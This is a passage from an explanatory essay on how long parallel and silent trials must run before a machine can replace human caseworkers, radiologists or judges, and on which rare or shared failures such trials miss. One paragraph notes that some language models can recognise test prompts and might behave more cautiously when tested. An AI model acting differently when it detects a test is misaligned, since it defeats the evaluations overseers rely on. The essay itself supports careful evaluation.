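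The Swedish results also show how few cases decide such a comparison. Among 55,581 women, the two radiologists flagged 250 of the cancers that the trial confirmed, the AI flagged 246, and together they flagged 269. So the radiologists and the AI both flagged 227, only the radiologists flagged 23, and only the AI flagged 19. If the two sides were equally good, the 42 cancers that only one side flagged would split at least this unevenly 64% of the time. The AI passed, with a 95% range from 7% fewer cancers than the radiologists to 4% more. But in about one in 2,400 women, it missed a cancer that the radiologists had flagged, which is about 40 times the rate of the caseworkers' grave failures.

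A trial can be small when the margin is wide and the two sides rarely differ. De Vries's *Reporting Summary* gives the calculation for a Scottish study of AI in breast screening. With a relative margin of 10%, the researchers needed only 65 confirmed cancers for 91.5% power. They expected the two sides to differ on 4.9% of the cancers, or about three.

### When the average hides the gravest failures

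Comparing all errors takes much less time than comparing only grave failures, because errors of any kind are far more common. Suppose caseworkers get 3% of applications wrong in some way and the machine gets 2% wrong. By the formula, the agency would need about 3,000 cases, or a day and a half, to get good evidence that the machine makes a third fewer errors. But the same machine could still cause twice as many grave failures, and finding that out would take 3.7 years.

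In a year, this machine would make 5,000 fewer ordinary errors than the caseworkers, such as payments that are slightly too low, but five more grave ones. The agency could weight each error by the harm it does. If a grave error counts as much as 500 ordinary ones, the machine does less harm than the caseworkers. At 1,000 the two are equal, and at 2,000 the machine does more harm. Because the result depends on the weights, the agency should fix them before the trial, along with its other acceptance criteria.

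But weighting doesn't make the test shorter. With a weight of 2,000, the seven or eight grave failures in a six-month trial would cause more than 99.9% of the random variation in the result, despite the 12,500 ordinary errors. The weighted total would favour the machine about 36% of the time, even though the caseworkers do less harm on this scale. It seems better to test grave failures separately and not let a good average make up for a bad result there.

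Sorting the discordant cases by severity helps show whether the extra cancers found are mostly harmless, which would be a serious objection to a higher detection rate. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, the AI replaced the second human reader. Two human readers found 40 cancers that the human and the AI missed, 35 of them high-risk. The human and the AI found 231 that the two humans missed, and 215 of these were high-risk, so the extra cancers were mostly not harmless.

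The number of cases falls quickly as the outcome gets more serious. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports on a randomised trial of 105,934 women that counted interval cancers, which are found between two screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group had 38 interval cancers with larger tumours, and the group without AI had 48. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

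### Which people to compare the machine with

"Human performance" could mean the performance of the average caseworker, the best one, or a team with its usual checks. An applicant can expect average performance if nobody checks the decision. The best caseworker's performance shows what is possible, but the agency can't assign every case to that person.

The agency probably can't identify the caseworker who best avoids grave failures. If 100 caseworkers each decide 20 applications a day, each will cause a grave failure about once in 20 years, so in any one year about 95 of them will cause none. The agency could rank them by ordinary errors, but the caseworker who makes the fewest may not be the best at avoiding grave failures.

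Differences between people can also be used to justify a wider margin. Dembrower and colleagues chose a margin of 15% because an earlier study had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists caught 15% fewer cancers than the most sensitive quarter. This is somewhat reasonable, since patients already face this variation, but it would let a hospital with excellent radiologists replace them with a system as poor as the least sensitive quarter.

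The best benchmark for a decision about replacing people is usually the whole process that the machine would replace, including supervisors and second opinions. Suppose a supervisor catches half of the caseworkers' grave failures before the letters go out, so the agency's rate is one in 200,000. A machine that fails once in 100,000 cases would match a caseworker working alone but fail twice as often as the agency. Detecting that difference would take 3.7 million cases, or 7.4 years, because halving both rates doubles the length of the test.

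The machine's decisions may go through the same checks, and these can remove its advantage as well as its mistakes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied the same Google system with the arbitration that British screening centres use, in which further readers settle disputed cases. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 65.4% of the cancers when the second reader was the AI and 55.7% when both readers were human. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had correctly flagged. Its lead fell from nearly ten percentage points to 1.2, with a 95% range from −0.7 to 3.2. This was enough to show that the AI was no worse within the five-point margin, but not that it was better.

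## Failures a parallel test does not record

A parallel test can record no failures even when many occurred. Reviewers open a file only when the machine and the caseworker disagree, so they never see the cases where both made the same mistake. Other failures go unrecorded because the machine's decision never took effect.

### When both are wrong

Suppose the machine and the caseworkers disagree on 3% of the 250,000 applications in the six-month trial. Reviewers read those 7,500 files, and the other 242,500 are archived without review. To check the archive, the agency draws 2,000 of its files at random, or 16 for each working day. Auditors decide these cases afresh and find no errors.

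By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate among the agreements is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. For 242,500 files, that allows about 360 shared errors in six months, while the agency's limit for grave failures is five a year. So the audit is good evidence against a common shared error but nearly useless for detecting a rare one. If the archive contained three wrong refusals, the auditors would have had only a 2.5% chance of drawing any of them.

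If the archive contains *k* failures shared by both systems and auditors read a fraction *f* of its files, the probability that they find none of these failures is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *f* gives the fraction of files they need to read, assuming they find nothing.

| Shared failures to rule out, with 95% confidence | Share of the archive to read | Files to read |
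|---|---|---|
| 360 or more | 0.8% | 2,000 |
| 100 or more | 3% | 7,200 |
| 10 or more | 26% | 63,000 |
| 3 or more | 63% | 153,000 |

The last row is about 20 times the work of reviewing all the disagreements.

If their rare errors were independent, the machine and the caseworker would almost never both get the same application wrong. But the machine may have learned from the caseworkers' past decisions, or both may follow the same faulty rule, as with the wage averaging in Michigan. Suppose the agency's manual wrongly counts fostering allowances as income, and the machine learned to do the same. If all 500 foster carers in the trial were wrongly refused as a result, the audit would have a 98% chance of including at least one. If only one in ten were, the audit would miss all 50 two times out of three.

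The auditors also need to check decisions against a different source from the one the caseworkers used. An auditor who applies the same manual to a foster carer's file will confirm the refusal. Checking against the law itself, or against tax records, would be slower but could expose the mistake.

Agreement among several experts doesn't show that a decision was correct either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes training a model on cases that experts consistently decide the same way, but only where people believe the consistency comes from expertise. Caseworkers could also agree because they all attended the same training course.

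### When only one decision has an outcome

Sometimes even a perfect auditor could not tell whether the human or the machine was right, because the answer depends on something that never happened. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that gave small loans and was exploring how machine learning could improve and scale up its loan officers' decisions. When an officer approved a loan that the machine would have refused, the company could wait to see whether the borrower repaid. It had no way to check this when the officer refused a loan that the machine would have approved, because no loan was made.

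Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The people whose decisions take effect determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Evaluating the machine only on the approved loans can mislead, because officers may have refused the others for reasons that aren't in the data, such as how an applicant behaved in the interview.

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, and 12 of those 90 default. A stricter officer approves 80 of 100 similar applicants, and nine default. The machine then refuses the ten it rates riskiest of the lenient officer's 90 loans. If six of those ten defaulted, six defaults remain among the other 80 loans, compared with nine among the stricter officer's 80.

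Contraction avoids guessing how loans that nobody made would have turned out, but it requires that the two officers see similar applicants, which is plausible if the company assigns applicants at random. It can't evaluate a machine that would approve more loans than the most lenient officer.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal version 2018) applied similar reasoning to bail, using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge decides whether each defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and in New York the judge may consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date. When a defendant is jailed, nobody can observe whether they would have turned up if released.

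Stricter judges jailed defendants at a rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges, and 18.7% fewer defendants missed court dates. If they had jailed people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. This calculation starts from people whom lenient judges released, so their outcomes are known.

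Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made all the decisions. Missed court dates would fall by about 25% at the same jailing rate, or the number of people in jail could fall by about 42% without more missed court dates. These larger claims are weaker because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so no one knows whether they would have missed court. The researchers estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that the judges saw nothing important that was missing from the records. They report similar results under fairly extreme versions of the opposite assumption, but those results also rely on estimated outcomes.

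### The Dane County experiment

A randomised experiment can replace some of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge decides whether to release the person without a deposit or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court or be arrested again, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation.

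The researchers showed the judge the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. In the other half, they computed it but kept it hidden, as in a parallel test. The judge always made the final decision. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and compares the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone.

The judge may release somebody who then commits a new crime, or demand bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers can observe only the first error. But random assignment makes the groups judged with and without the score alike, so the same share of people in each would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge correctly releases 60% of all arrested people with the score and 58% without it, the score must reduce unnecessary bail by two percentage points, whatever the actual rate of unnecessary bail is.

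The score alone is harder to evaluate because it never decided a case. In an earlier version of the study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score.

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Researchers could check for a new arrest in the 195 cases where the score was harsher, because the judge released the person, but not in the 89 cases where the score was more lenient. If all 89 people would have committed a new crime, the judge was right in all of those cases, and if none would have, the score was. The 89 cases are 9.4% of the total, so the difference between the two error rates can move by 9.4 percentage points in either direction, a range of 19 points before allowing for chance.

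In the other group, where the judge saw the score, the judge set bail against its advice in only 70 of 948 cases, so more outcomes were visible. That group alone would give a narrower range, about 15 points, and combining the groups can narrow it further. According to D'Amour, this gives a tighter range than comparing the machine only with the most lenient decision-maker, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did.

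The judge agreed with the score about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but the judge's decisions did not improve significantly. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For releases followed by a new crime, the difference was generally not statistically significant.

Whether the judge or the score did better also depends on how much each kind of error matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was preferable if one unnecessary bail demand counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new crime. At lower weights, the comparison was inconclusive. The score was not clearly preferable at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

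The same method can evaluate a machine that was not part of the experiment. The researchers gave the same information to Llama 3, an older language model, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. An agency that ran such an experiment could therefore reuse the data to evaluate a later version of its machine.

These interim results cover the first 12 of 30 months and about 40% of the cases, all from one county. They also don't show that judges are generally right to overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions elsewhere with methods designed for the same missing outcomes, and found that 90% of judges in those courts did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

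Missing outcomes are a much bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose that in 2,500 of the agency's 7,500 disagreements, the caseworker granted a claim that the machine would have refused. All these households received their money, so nobody can observe whether a refusal would have left them without an income. Outcomes alone therefore show only that the machine would have caused between zero and 2,500 grave failures in these cases. The upper figure is one in 100 applications, or 1,000 times the agency's limit.

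Reviewers can usually tell from the files whether a refusal was wrong, because the law usually determines the answer. They have to guess, in part, whether it would also have left the household with nothing, since a relative might have helped or another benefit might have covered the gap. The agency could avoid this guesswork by defining a grave failure as a wrong refusal of a household with no other *recorded* income. That definition captures the harm less precisely, but reviewers can count the cases that meet it.

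### When the machine's decisions have no effect

The Dane County analysis assumes that an arrested person's behaviour depends on the judge's decision and not on whether the judge saw a score. It also assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in later ones. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more credible. Neither assumption is safe once a machine openly takes over the decisions, because applicants and staff will know about it and adapt.

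Suppose the machine wrongly refuses claims with an unusual combination of answers, which occurs in one application in a million. This would cause one failure every two years, and the trial would almost certainly miss it. After the handover, an advice website publishes a template containing this combination, and one applicant in 1,000 uses it. The machine now wrongly refuses 500 claims a year, although its software hasn't changed. Applicants could also learn which false statements the machine doesn't check.

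Staff responses can make failures more or less harmful. When a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim, the applicant may phone and get the decision corrected the same afternoon. A parallel test can't show whether anyone will answer the phone once the system is making the decisions, or whether that person will feel able to overrule it. An applicant who reapplies may get a different caseworker, but the same system will probably refuse the same file again. The test would count this as one failure, though the applicant might be refused several times in a row.

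Medical researchers have the same problem. The British chest X-ray evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid the system's output, so it could not measure how much automation bias or delay to patients the system would cause in ordinary use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of heart-rhythm treatment, leaves automation bias and clinicians' overrides to later studies, in which clinicians see the recommendations.

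Those later studies do not always have to be randomised trials. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside hospital records, suggests a cheaper option for systems that show doctors a warning only above a certain risk score. Researchers can compare patients just above and just below that cut-off. These patients are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the warning. This method measures the effect only for patients near the cut-off, and it works only if doctors are shown the warnings.

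A machine may also behave differently because it is in a test. Since 2025, researchers have reported that some large language models can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. A parallel test contains fewer clues than invented cases do, because the files are real and arrive in the usual order. But a system that sends payment orders, for instance, might receive dummy replies that a live one would not. If the system acts more cautiously when it detects these replies, a longer trial won't help, because none of the cases show its ordinary behaviour. The agency can at least make the test connection look the same as the live one.

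### How missed failures lengthen a test

If reviewers notice only a share *d* of failures, the chance that a decision produces a *noticed* failure is *pd*. If they notice none in *n* decisions, the rule of three puts the upper bound on *pd* at about 3/*n*, so the upper bound on *p* is about

3 / (*nd*)

If reviewers notice one failure, the bound is about 4.7/(*nd*) instead. The table assumes that they notice none.

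| Share of failures noticed | Upper bound after six months | Grave failures a year at that rate | Time to show a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 in 100,000 | 6 | 7.2 months |
| 80% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 7.5 | 9 months |
| 50% | 2.4 in 100,000 | 12 | 14 months |
| 20% | 6 in 100,000 | 30 | 3 years |
| 10% | 12 in 100,000 | 60 | 6 years |

*d* depends mostly on what proportion of the machine's failures the caseworkers also make. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the machine's failures among the disagreements, and auditors read 2,000 of the agreements, or 0.8%. If the caseworkers also make half of the machine's failures, *d* is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.008, or about 45%. If they make nine in ten, *d* is only about 10%. In both cases, the audit adds less than one percentage point to *d*.

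The agency can test its reviewers by secretly mixing files with known errors into their work. If they find 40 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, although the true rate could be as low as about 68%. But somebody already knew how to recognise the planted errors. The test also doesn't reveal how many failures are shared, because reviewers don't see those files. The agency therefore has to assume a value for the overlap, and it would be sensible to report the bound for several values.

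Slow outcomes also reduce *d*. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model at Amsterdam's university medical centre that runs silently every morning on that day's heart outpatients and predicts whether each will die or have an unplanned hospital admission within two years. By the end of a six-month trial of such a model, researchers would have followed the average patient for three months. If these events were spread evenly over the two years, only about an eighth would have happened by then, and the bound on missed cases would be eight times as high as with complete follow-up.

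### Silent trials in medicine

Medicine has the most published experience with parallel tests, but that experience is spread unevenly. *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for running silent trials in pathology, reports that the 75 silent trials in the scoping review came from 16 countries. As far as the system's developers know, their earlier trial was the only one in the review to test a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides.

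In a newer review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) looked for peer-reviewed evidence up to February 2026 on how medical AI performs after development. Only 18 studies or reports qualified, including silent trials and studies of systems in use. Direct evidence from live use was scarce and came mostly from radiology and rich countries. The reviewers name feedback loops and automation bias among the problems that can emerge once a system is in use.

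Two recent trials give an idea of the usual scale. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, from January to June 2024. The model predicted how long each child would stay, for 1,052 admissions. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month trial in 2025 of a system that searches doctors' notes for immune-related side effects of cancer treatment. The trial covered 884 notes.

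The second trial could easily look larger than it was. The system made 36 judgments about each of 884 notes, including the severity of each of six side effects and the certainty of the diagnosis, for a total of 31,824. But if one badly written note can spoil all 36 judgments, the number of independent cases is closer to 884. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be one in 295 instead of one in 10,600.

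However, such errors were common. The system's severity grades matched human reviewers' grades in 62% of notes, and its overall performance was lower than on stored cases. A trial of 884 notes is large enough to show this. But Great Ormond Street would have to run its silent trial for about 143 years without a grave failure to show that such failures occur less than once in 100,000 admissions.

The two trials also differ in how researchers determined the correct answer. Every child eventually leaves hospital, whatever the model predicted or anyone decided about treatment, so the London researchers could compare each prediction with a recorded fact. The trial of side effects relied on people reading the same notes as the machine, and both could miss something a doctor never wrote down. In the kidney trial, Kwong and colleagues defined a blockage by whether surgeons operated. If the model predicted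 surgery and surgeons operated on a child who didn't need it, the researchers would count the prediction as correct.

Silent trials are better at revealing faulty data connections and mistakes in how developers chose their stored cases. *DEPLOYR* gives the example of developers who exclude patients because of something learned only after the model's prediction. They might leave out everyone who later moved to another hospital. A live system can't exclude these patients, because nobody knows yet who will move, so its accuracy may fall.

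Many trials also do not measure clinical performance. Lana Tikhomirov, corresponding author on the review of 75 trials, told Adelaide University that some trials reported measures of little use to clinicians and others did not detail how the model performed in a clinical setting. Her co-author Melissa McCradden, who leads a project writing guidance for silent trials, would like hospitals to be required to run one before they adopt an AI tool. Such a requirement would probably catch many faults like the one in the kidney images. But a trial as large as Great Ormond Street's has only a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

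## Rare situations that more decisions do not bring sooner

Great Ormond Street could detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 admissions much sooner if it pooled its trial with those of other hospitals. Such failures are scattered among individual patients, so ten times as many patients will include about ten times as many failures. Other failures occur only in a particular situation, such as a flood, a market crash or a change of law. The machine may decide correctly for years and then make hundreds of wrong decisions in a week when that situation arises.

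Suppose a flood drives thousands of households from their homes once every ten years on average. Many then apply for benefits without proof of address, and the machine wrongly refuses 1,000 of them, leaving them with no income. Over ten years and 5 million decisions, that is 20 grave failures per 100,000 decisions, or 20 times the agency's limit. A six-month trial without a flood would contain none of them, so the agency would calculate an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.2 per 100,000, about 17 times lower than the true long-run rate.

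### The chance that a trial includes the situation

To find the chance that a trial of length *T* includes a situation that comes once every *R* years on average (its return period), divide the trial into *k* short, equal parts. If a flood is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that one starts in a given part is about *T*/(*kR*). The chance that none starts during the whole trial is then (1 − *T*/(*kR*))<sup>*k*</sup>. As the parts get shorter, this approaches exp(−*T*/*R*), so the chance of at least one flood is

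1 − exp(−*T*/*R*)

A six-month trial has a 4.9% chance of including a ten-year flood (*T*/*R* = 0.05). For a 95% chance, the trial must run for *R* × ln 20, or about three return periods. This is the rule of three applied to years instead of decisions.

| Return period | Chance that a six-month trial includes the situation | Trial length for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 3 years |
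| 5 years | 9.5% | 15 years |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 30 years |
| 50 years | 1.0% | 150 years |

The formula doesn't include the number of applications, so an agency that decided 20,000 a day instead of 2,000 would still wait 30 years. If a machine is used for ten years, there is a 63% chance that a ten-year flood will occur in that time, though one most likely didn't occur during its six-month trial.

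The formula applies to situations that occur at random. The agency knows when December and the new tax year start, so it can schedule the trial to include them. A change of law usually has a known date too, but the agency can't collect real applications under the new law before it takes effect.

The return period of a random situation is often little more than a guess. If 40 years of records contain one severe flood, the obvious estimate is 40 years, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 780 years.

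There may also be many rare situations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that driverless cars face a "heavy tail", a huge number of situations each very unlikely but together too common to ignore. If the agency faced 20 unrelated situations, each with a ten-year return period, a six-month trial would include one of them on average. After the handover, the machine would encounter about two a year, and most would be new to it.

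### When every site has the same event

A group of agencies will encounter local situations sooner than one agency. If sixty sites in different river valleys each ran a six-month trial, together they would cover 30 site-years and have a 95% chance of including at least one ten-year flood. But if the sixty sites lay in only six valleys, and each flood affected every site in its valley, they would cover only three independent years, and the chance would fall to 26%. A recession affects all sixty sites at once, so the chance of including a ten-year recession would be 4.9%, the same as for a single site.

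Driverless cars also face rare situations that more driving does not bring sooner, such as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Koopman urges operators to plan for a surge of cars needing remote help at once.

The Covid-19 pandemic is a well-documented example. Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. They used one alert threshold throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the figures by the week of the first Covid-19 case.

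| Week | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before the first case | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, 9% or 10% of patients had an alert each week. Nothing in those roughly 570,000 patient-days at 24 hospitals would have warned staff about April. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%.

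Part of the change came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left a smaller and sicker group of patients. If the only difference had been that patients without alerts stayed away, the number of alerts would have stayed the same and the share would have risen to 14%, not 21%. The patients in hospital must also have become more likely to trigger an alert.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct, but even correct alerts can overwhelm staff. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many.

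### A thousand failures from one cause

When a rare situation occurs during a trial, the agency can easily overestimate how much it has learned. Suppose the flood comes during the six months and the machine wrongly refuses 1,000 households. If the agency treats these as independent failures, it will conclude with 90% confidence that the machine causes between 1,900 and 2,100 grave failures a year.

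But the trial contained only one flood in half a year, so the 90% range for the frequency of floods runs from about one in ten years to more than nine a year. At 1,000 refusals per flood, that is 100 to 9,500 grave failures a year. The refusals are good evidence of what the machine does in a flood like this one, but they count as only one observation of how often such floods happen.

Statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information is lost when cases come in groups:

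design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, such as the applications that depend on one employer's wage file. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the cases in a group are independent and 1 if they all fail or all succeed together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

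*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.05. For rare failures, *ρ* is roughly the chance that another case in a group fails if one does. So if one application fails, each of the other 19 in its group has about a 5% chance of failing too, which adds 0.95 failures on average. The design effect is therefore 1.95, and the agency's 250,000 decisions would provide about as much information as 128,000 independent ones.

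Larger groups reduce the effective sample size far more. Suppose that all 2,000 applications on a working day depend on the same overnight data update, and *ρ* is again 0.05. The design effect is then about 101, and the six-month trial is equivalent to only 2,477 independent decisions. Doubling the daily volume would raise this only to 2,488, because the trial would still contain 125 days. The guide likewise says that the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

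In education, most values of *ρ* lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. But *ρ* could be close to 1 for applications that share a corrupted wage file, because they may all fail, whereas students who share a seminar still think for themselves.

After a trial without failures, the agency can't estimate *ρ* because it has no failures to compare. Counting bursts is simpler, with a burst defined as all the failures from one cause. If six months pass without a burst, the rule of three gives an upper limit of six bursts a year. If each burst were one corrupted wage file that caused 40 wrong refusals, the upper limit would be 240 grave failures a year instead of six. The agency has to judge the likely size of a burst from how many applications a single file or rule can affect.

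### Kinds of case the trial has not met

Trial data can be used to roughly estimate how often new kinds of application will appear. Suppose reviewers sort the 250,000 applications into kinds, for example by household and source of income, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next application is of a new kind is the number of kinds that appeared once divided by the number of applications, which is 40/250,000, or one in 6,250. At 500,000 applications a year, the agency should expect about 80 a year of kinds that the trial did not include.

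This method works because 40 of the 250,000 applications are the only ones of their kind. An application picked at random therefore has a 40 in 250,000 chance of being a kind not found among the others, and the next one to arrive should have nearly the same chance of being new. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

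The machine may decide a new kind of case correctly. But if it wrongly refused one in ten of these 80 applications and left those households with no income, that would add eight grave failures a year, which is more than the agency's limit of five.

The estimate can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/*n*)

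For 250,000 applications, this is about one percentage point, so the guaranteed range runs from zero to more than 5,000 applications a year. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of kinds, and the error is usually much smaller. *STADS* describes the estimator as close to the best available in practice. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that without some assumption about the mix, no method can guarantee a small *percentage* error, even with a very large sample.

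The result also depends on how finely reviewers sort the cases. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used a related measure, the share of cases that belong to kinds with too few examples. That share rose when they split 14 activities in motion-sensor data into 78 kinds, based on body tilt and intensity of movement.

An agency that sorted applications only by type of benefit might find no kind that appeared only once. If it sorted them by the full set of answers, nearly every application would be unique. A sensible rule is to put two applications in the same kind if a fault that affected one would probably affect the other, and to define the kinds before the trial.

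*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) counts only new kinds of *failure*. Its method gives an upper bound on the chance of a new kind, which testers can check after every case, stopping as soon as it falls below an acceptable limit. The method works like a gambler betting repeatedly against new kinds of failure, who gains money on each case without one and loses money on each case with one. While the chance of a new kind is above the limit, the odds don't favour the gambler, so a large win is good evidence that the chance has fallen below it.

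One study examined records of AI agents writing software, with 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of meeting a new kind was below 10%. By the rule of three, 30 sessions without a failure would have been enough for that limit, but these agents failed often and in many different ways.

All these methods assume that cases are drawn independently from an unchanging mix, and a flood violates that assumption. If the flood had come during the trial, its thousand applications would have counted as one kind seen a thousand times and added nothing to the 40. The figure of 80 applications a year therefore covers only rare cases that are scattered over time.

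### When the cases change

Li and colleagues note that testing would be hopeless if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one case to the next, because past cases would provide no information about the next one. Most real changes are gradual, but even a modest change in the mix of cases can invalidate a bound.

For example, suppose the machine causes a grave failure in one in 1,000 applications from people with irregular earnings and one in a million of the rest. If irregular earners make up 0.5% of applicants, the machine will cause three grave failures a year, which is within the limit. If their share rises to 2%, it will cause more than ten, even though the machine is the same and its failure rate for each group hasn't changed.

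*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures slow drift in another sepsis model, this one for intensive care. Its developers trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010. Out of 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 would have sepsis, and the model would miss one more of them than it would have in 2008 to 2010. It would also raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. If false alarms had increased steadily over nine years, each half-year would have added only about 0.4 per 100 patients, which staff could easily overlook in a six-month trial.

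Researchers have no settled way to allow for this when they calculate a bound. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists it as a practical challenge for driverless cars, whose mix of situations changes with every new road and set of roadworks.

### When the machine changes

Suppose the supplier replaces the model every three months. Each version then decides 125,000 applications, so even if no grave failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.4 in 100,000, or 12 grave failures a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 takes 7.2 months of testing a single version, so the agency could not show this for any version even if it kept testing for decades. A version that spent its three months in a parallel test would be out of date by the time it could take over.

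If the agency treated all versions as one machine, two years without a grave failure would lower the bound to 0.3 in 100,000, or 1.5 a year. The difference between 12 and 1.5 depends only on whether the agency counts the evidence from earlier versions.

Littlewood's advice to restart the count after every change is cautious. The argument against it is that updates often change little, and developers usually release them because they did better in the developers' own tests. An assessor may therefore have good reason to think the new version is no worse, and should be able to give the old record some weight.

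*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how far an old version's record can reduce the testing a new version needs. It assumes the least favourable beliefs compatible with what the assessor claims to know. The aim is to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Given strong prior evidence of sound engineering, the old version needs about 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% certainty it needs 170 million.

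If the assessor has a one-in-five doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor now has more driving data. This is because the assessor gave the old version direct credit for its engineering, but gives the new one credit only through the belief that it is no worse. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles by the old version increase the number the new one needs, because they make it more likely that the old version is exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

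Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this approach to a car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving helps less and less. They leave software updates to future work, and the case for carrying evidence over is probably weaker there.

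A good trend across versions is not enough either, because the latest update may have made the system much worse even if updates improve it on average. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that a forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until the next failure. Retraining is especially hard to assess because it can change the decision on any application, whereas editing one rule affects only the applications that rule applies to.

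The agency can at least measure how much an update changes. It could run both versions on the 250,000 stored applications and have reviewers check every case where the decisions differ. If there are 500 such cases, the old results still hold for the other 249,500. This comparison is much less useful if the supplier trained the new version on the same applications. It also doesn't test situations the trial never included, so two versions that agree on every stored application could still behave very differently in a flood.

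## Miles predicted and miles driven in the testing of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best public record for comparing a calculated test length with the testing actually done. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. By then, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project, now called Waymo, has since driven more than 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

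### The RAND calculation

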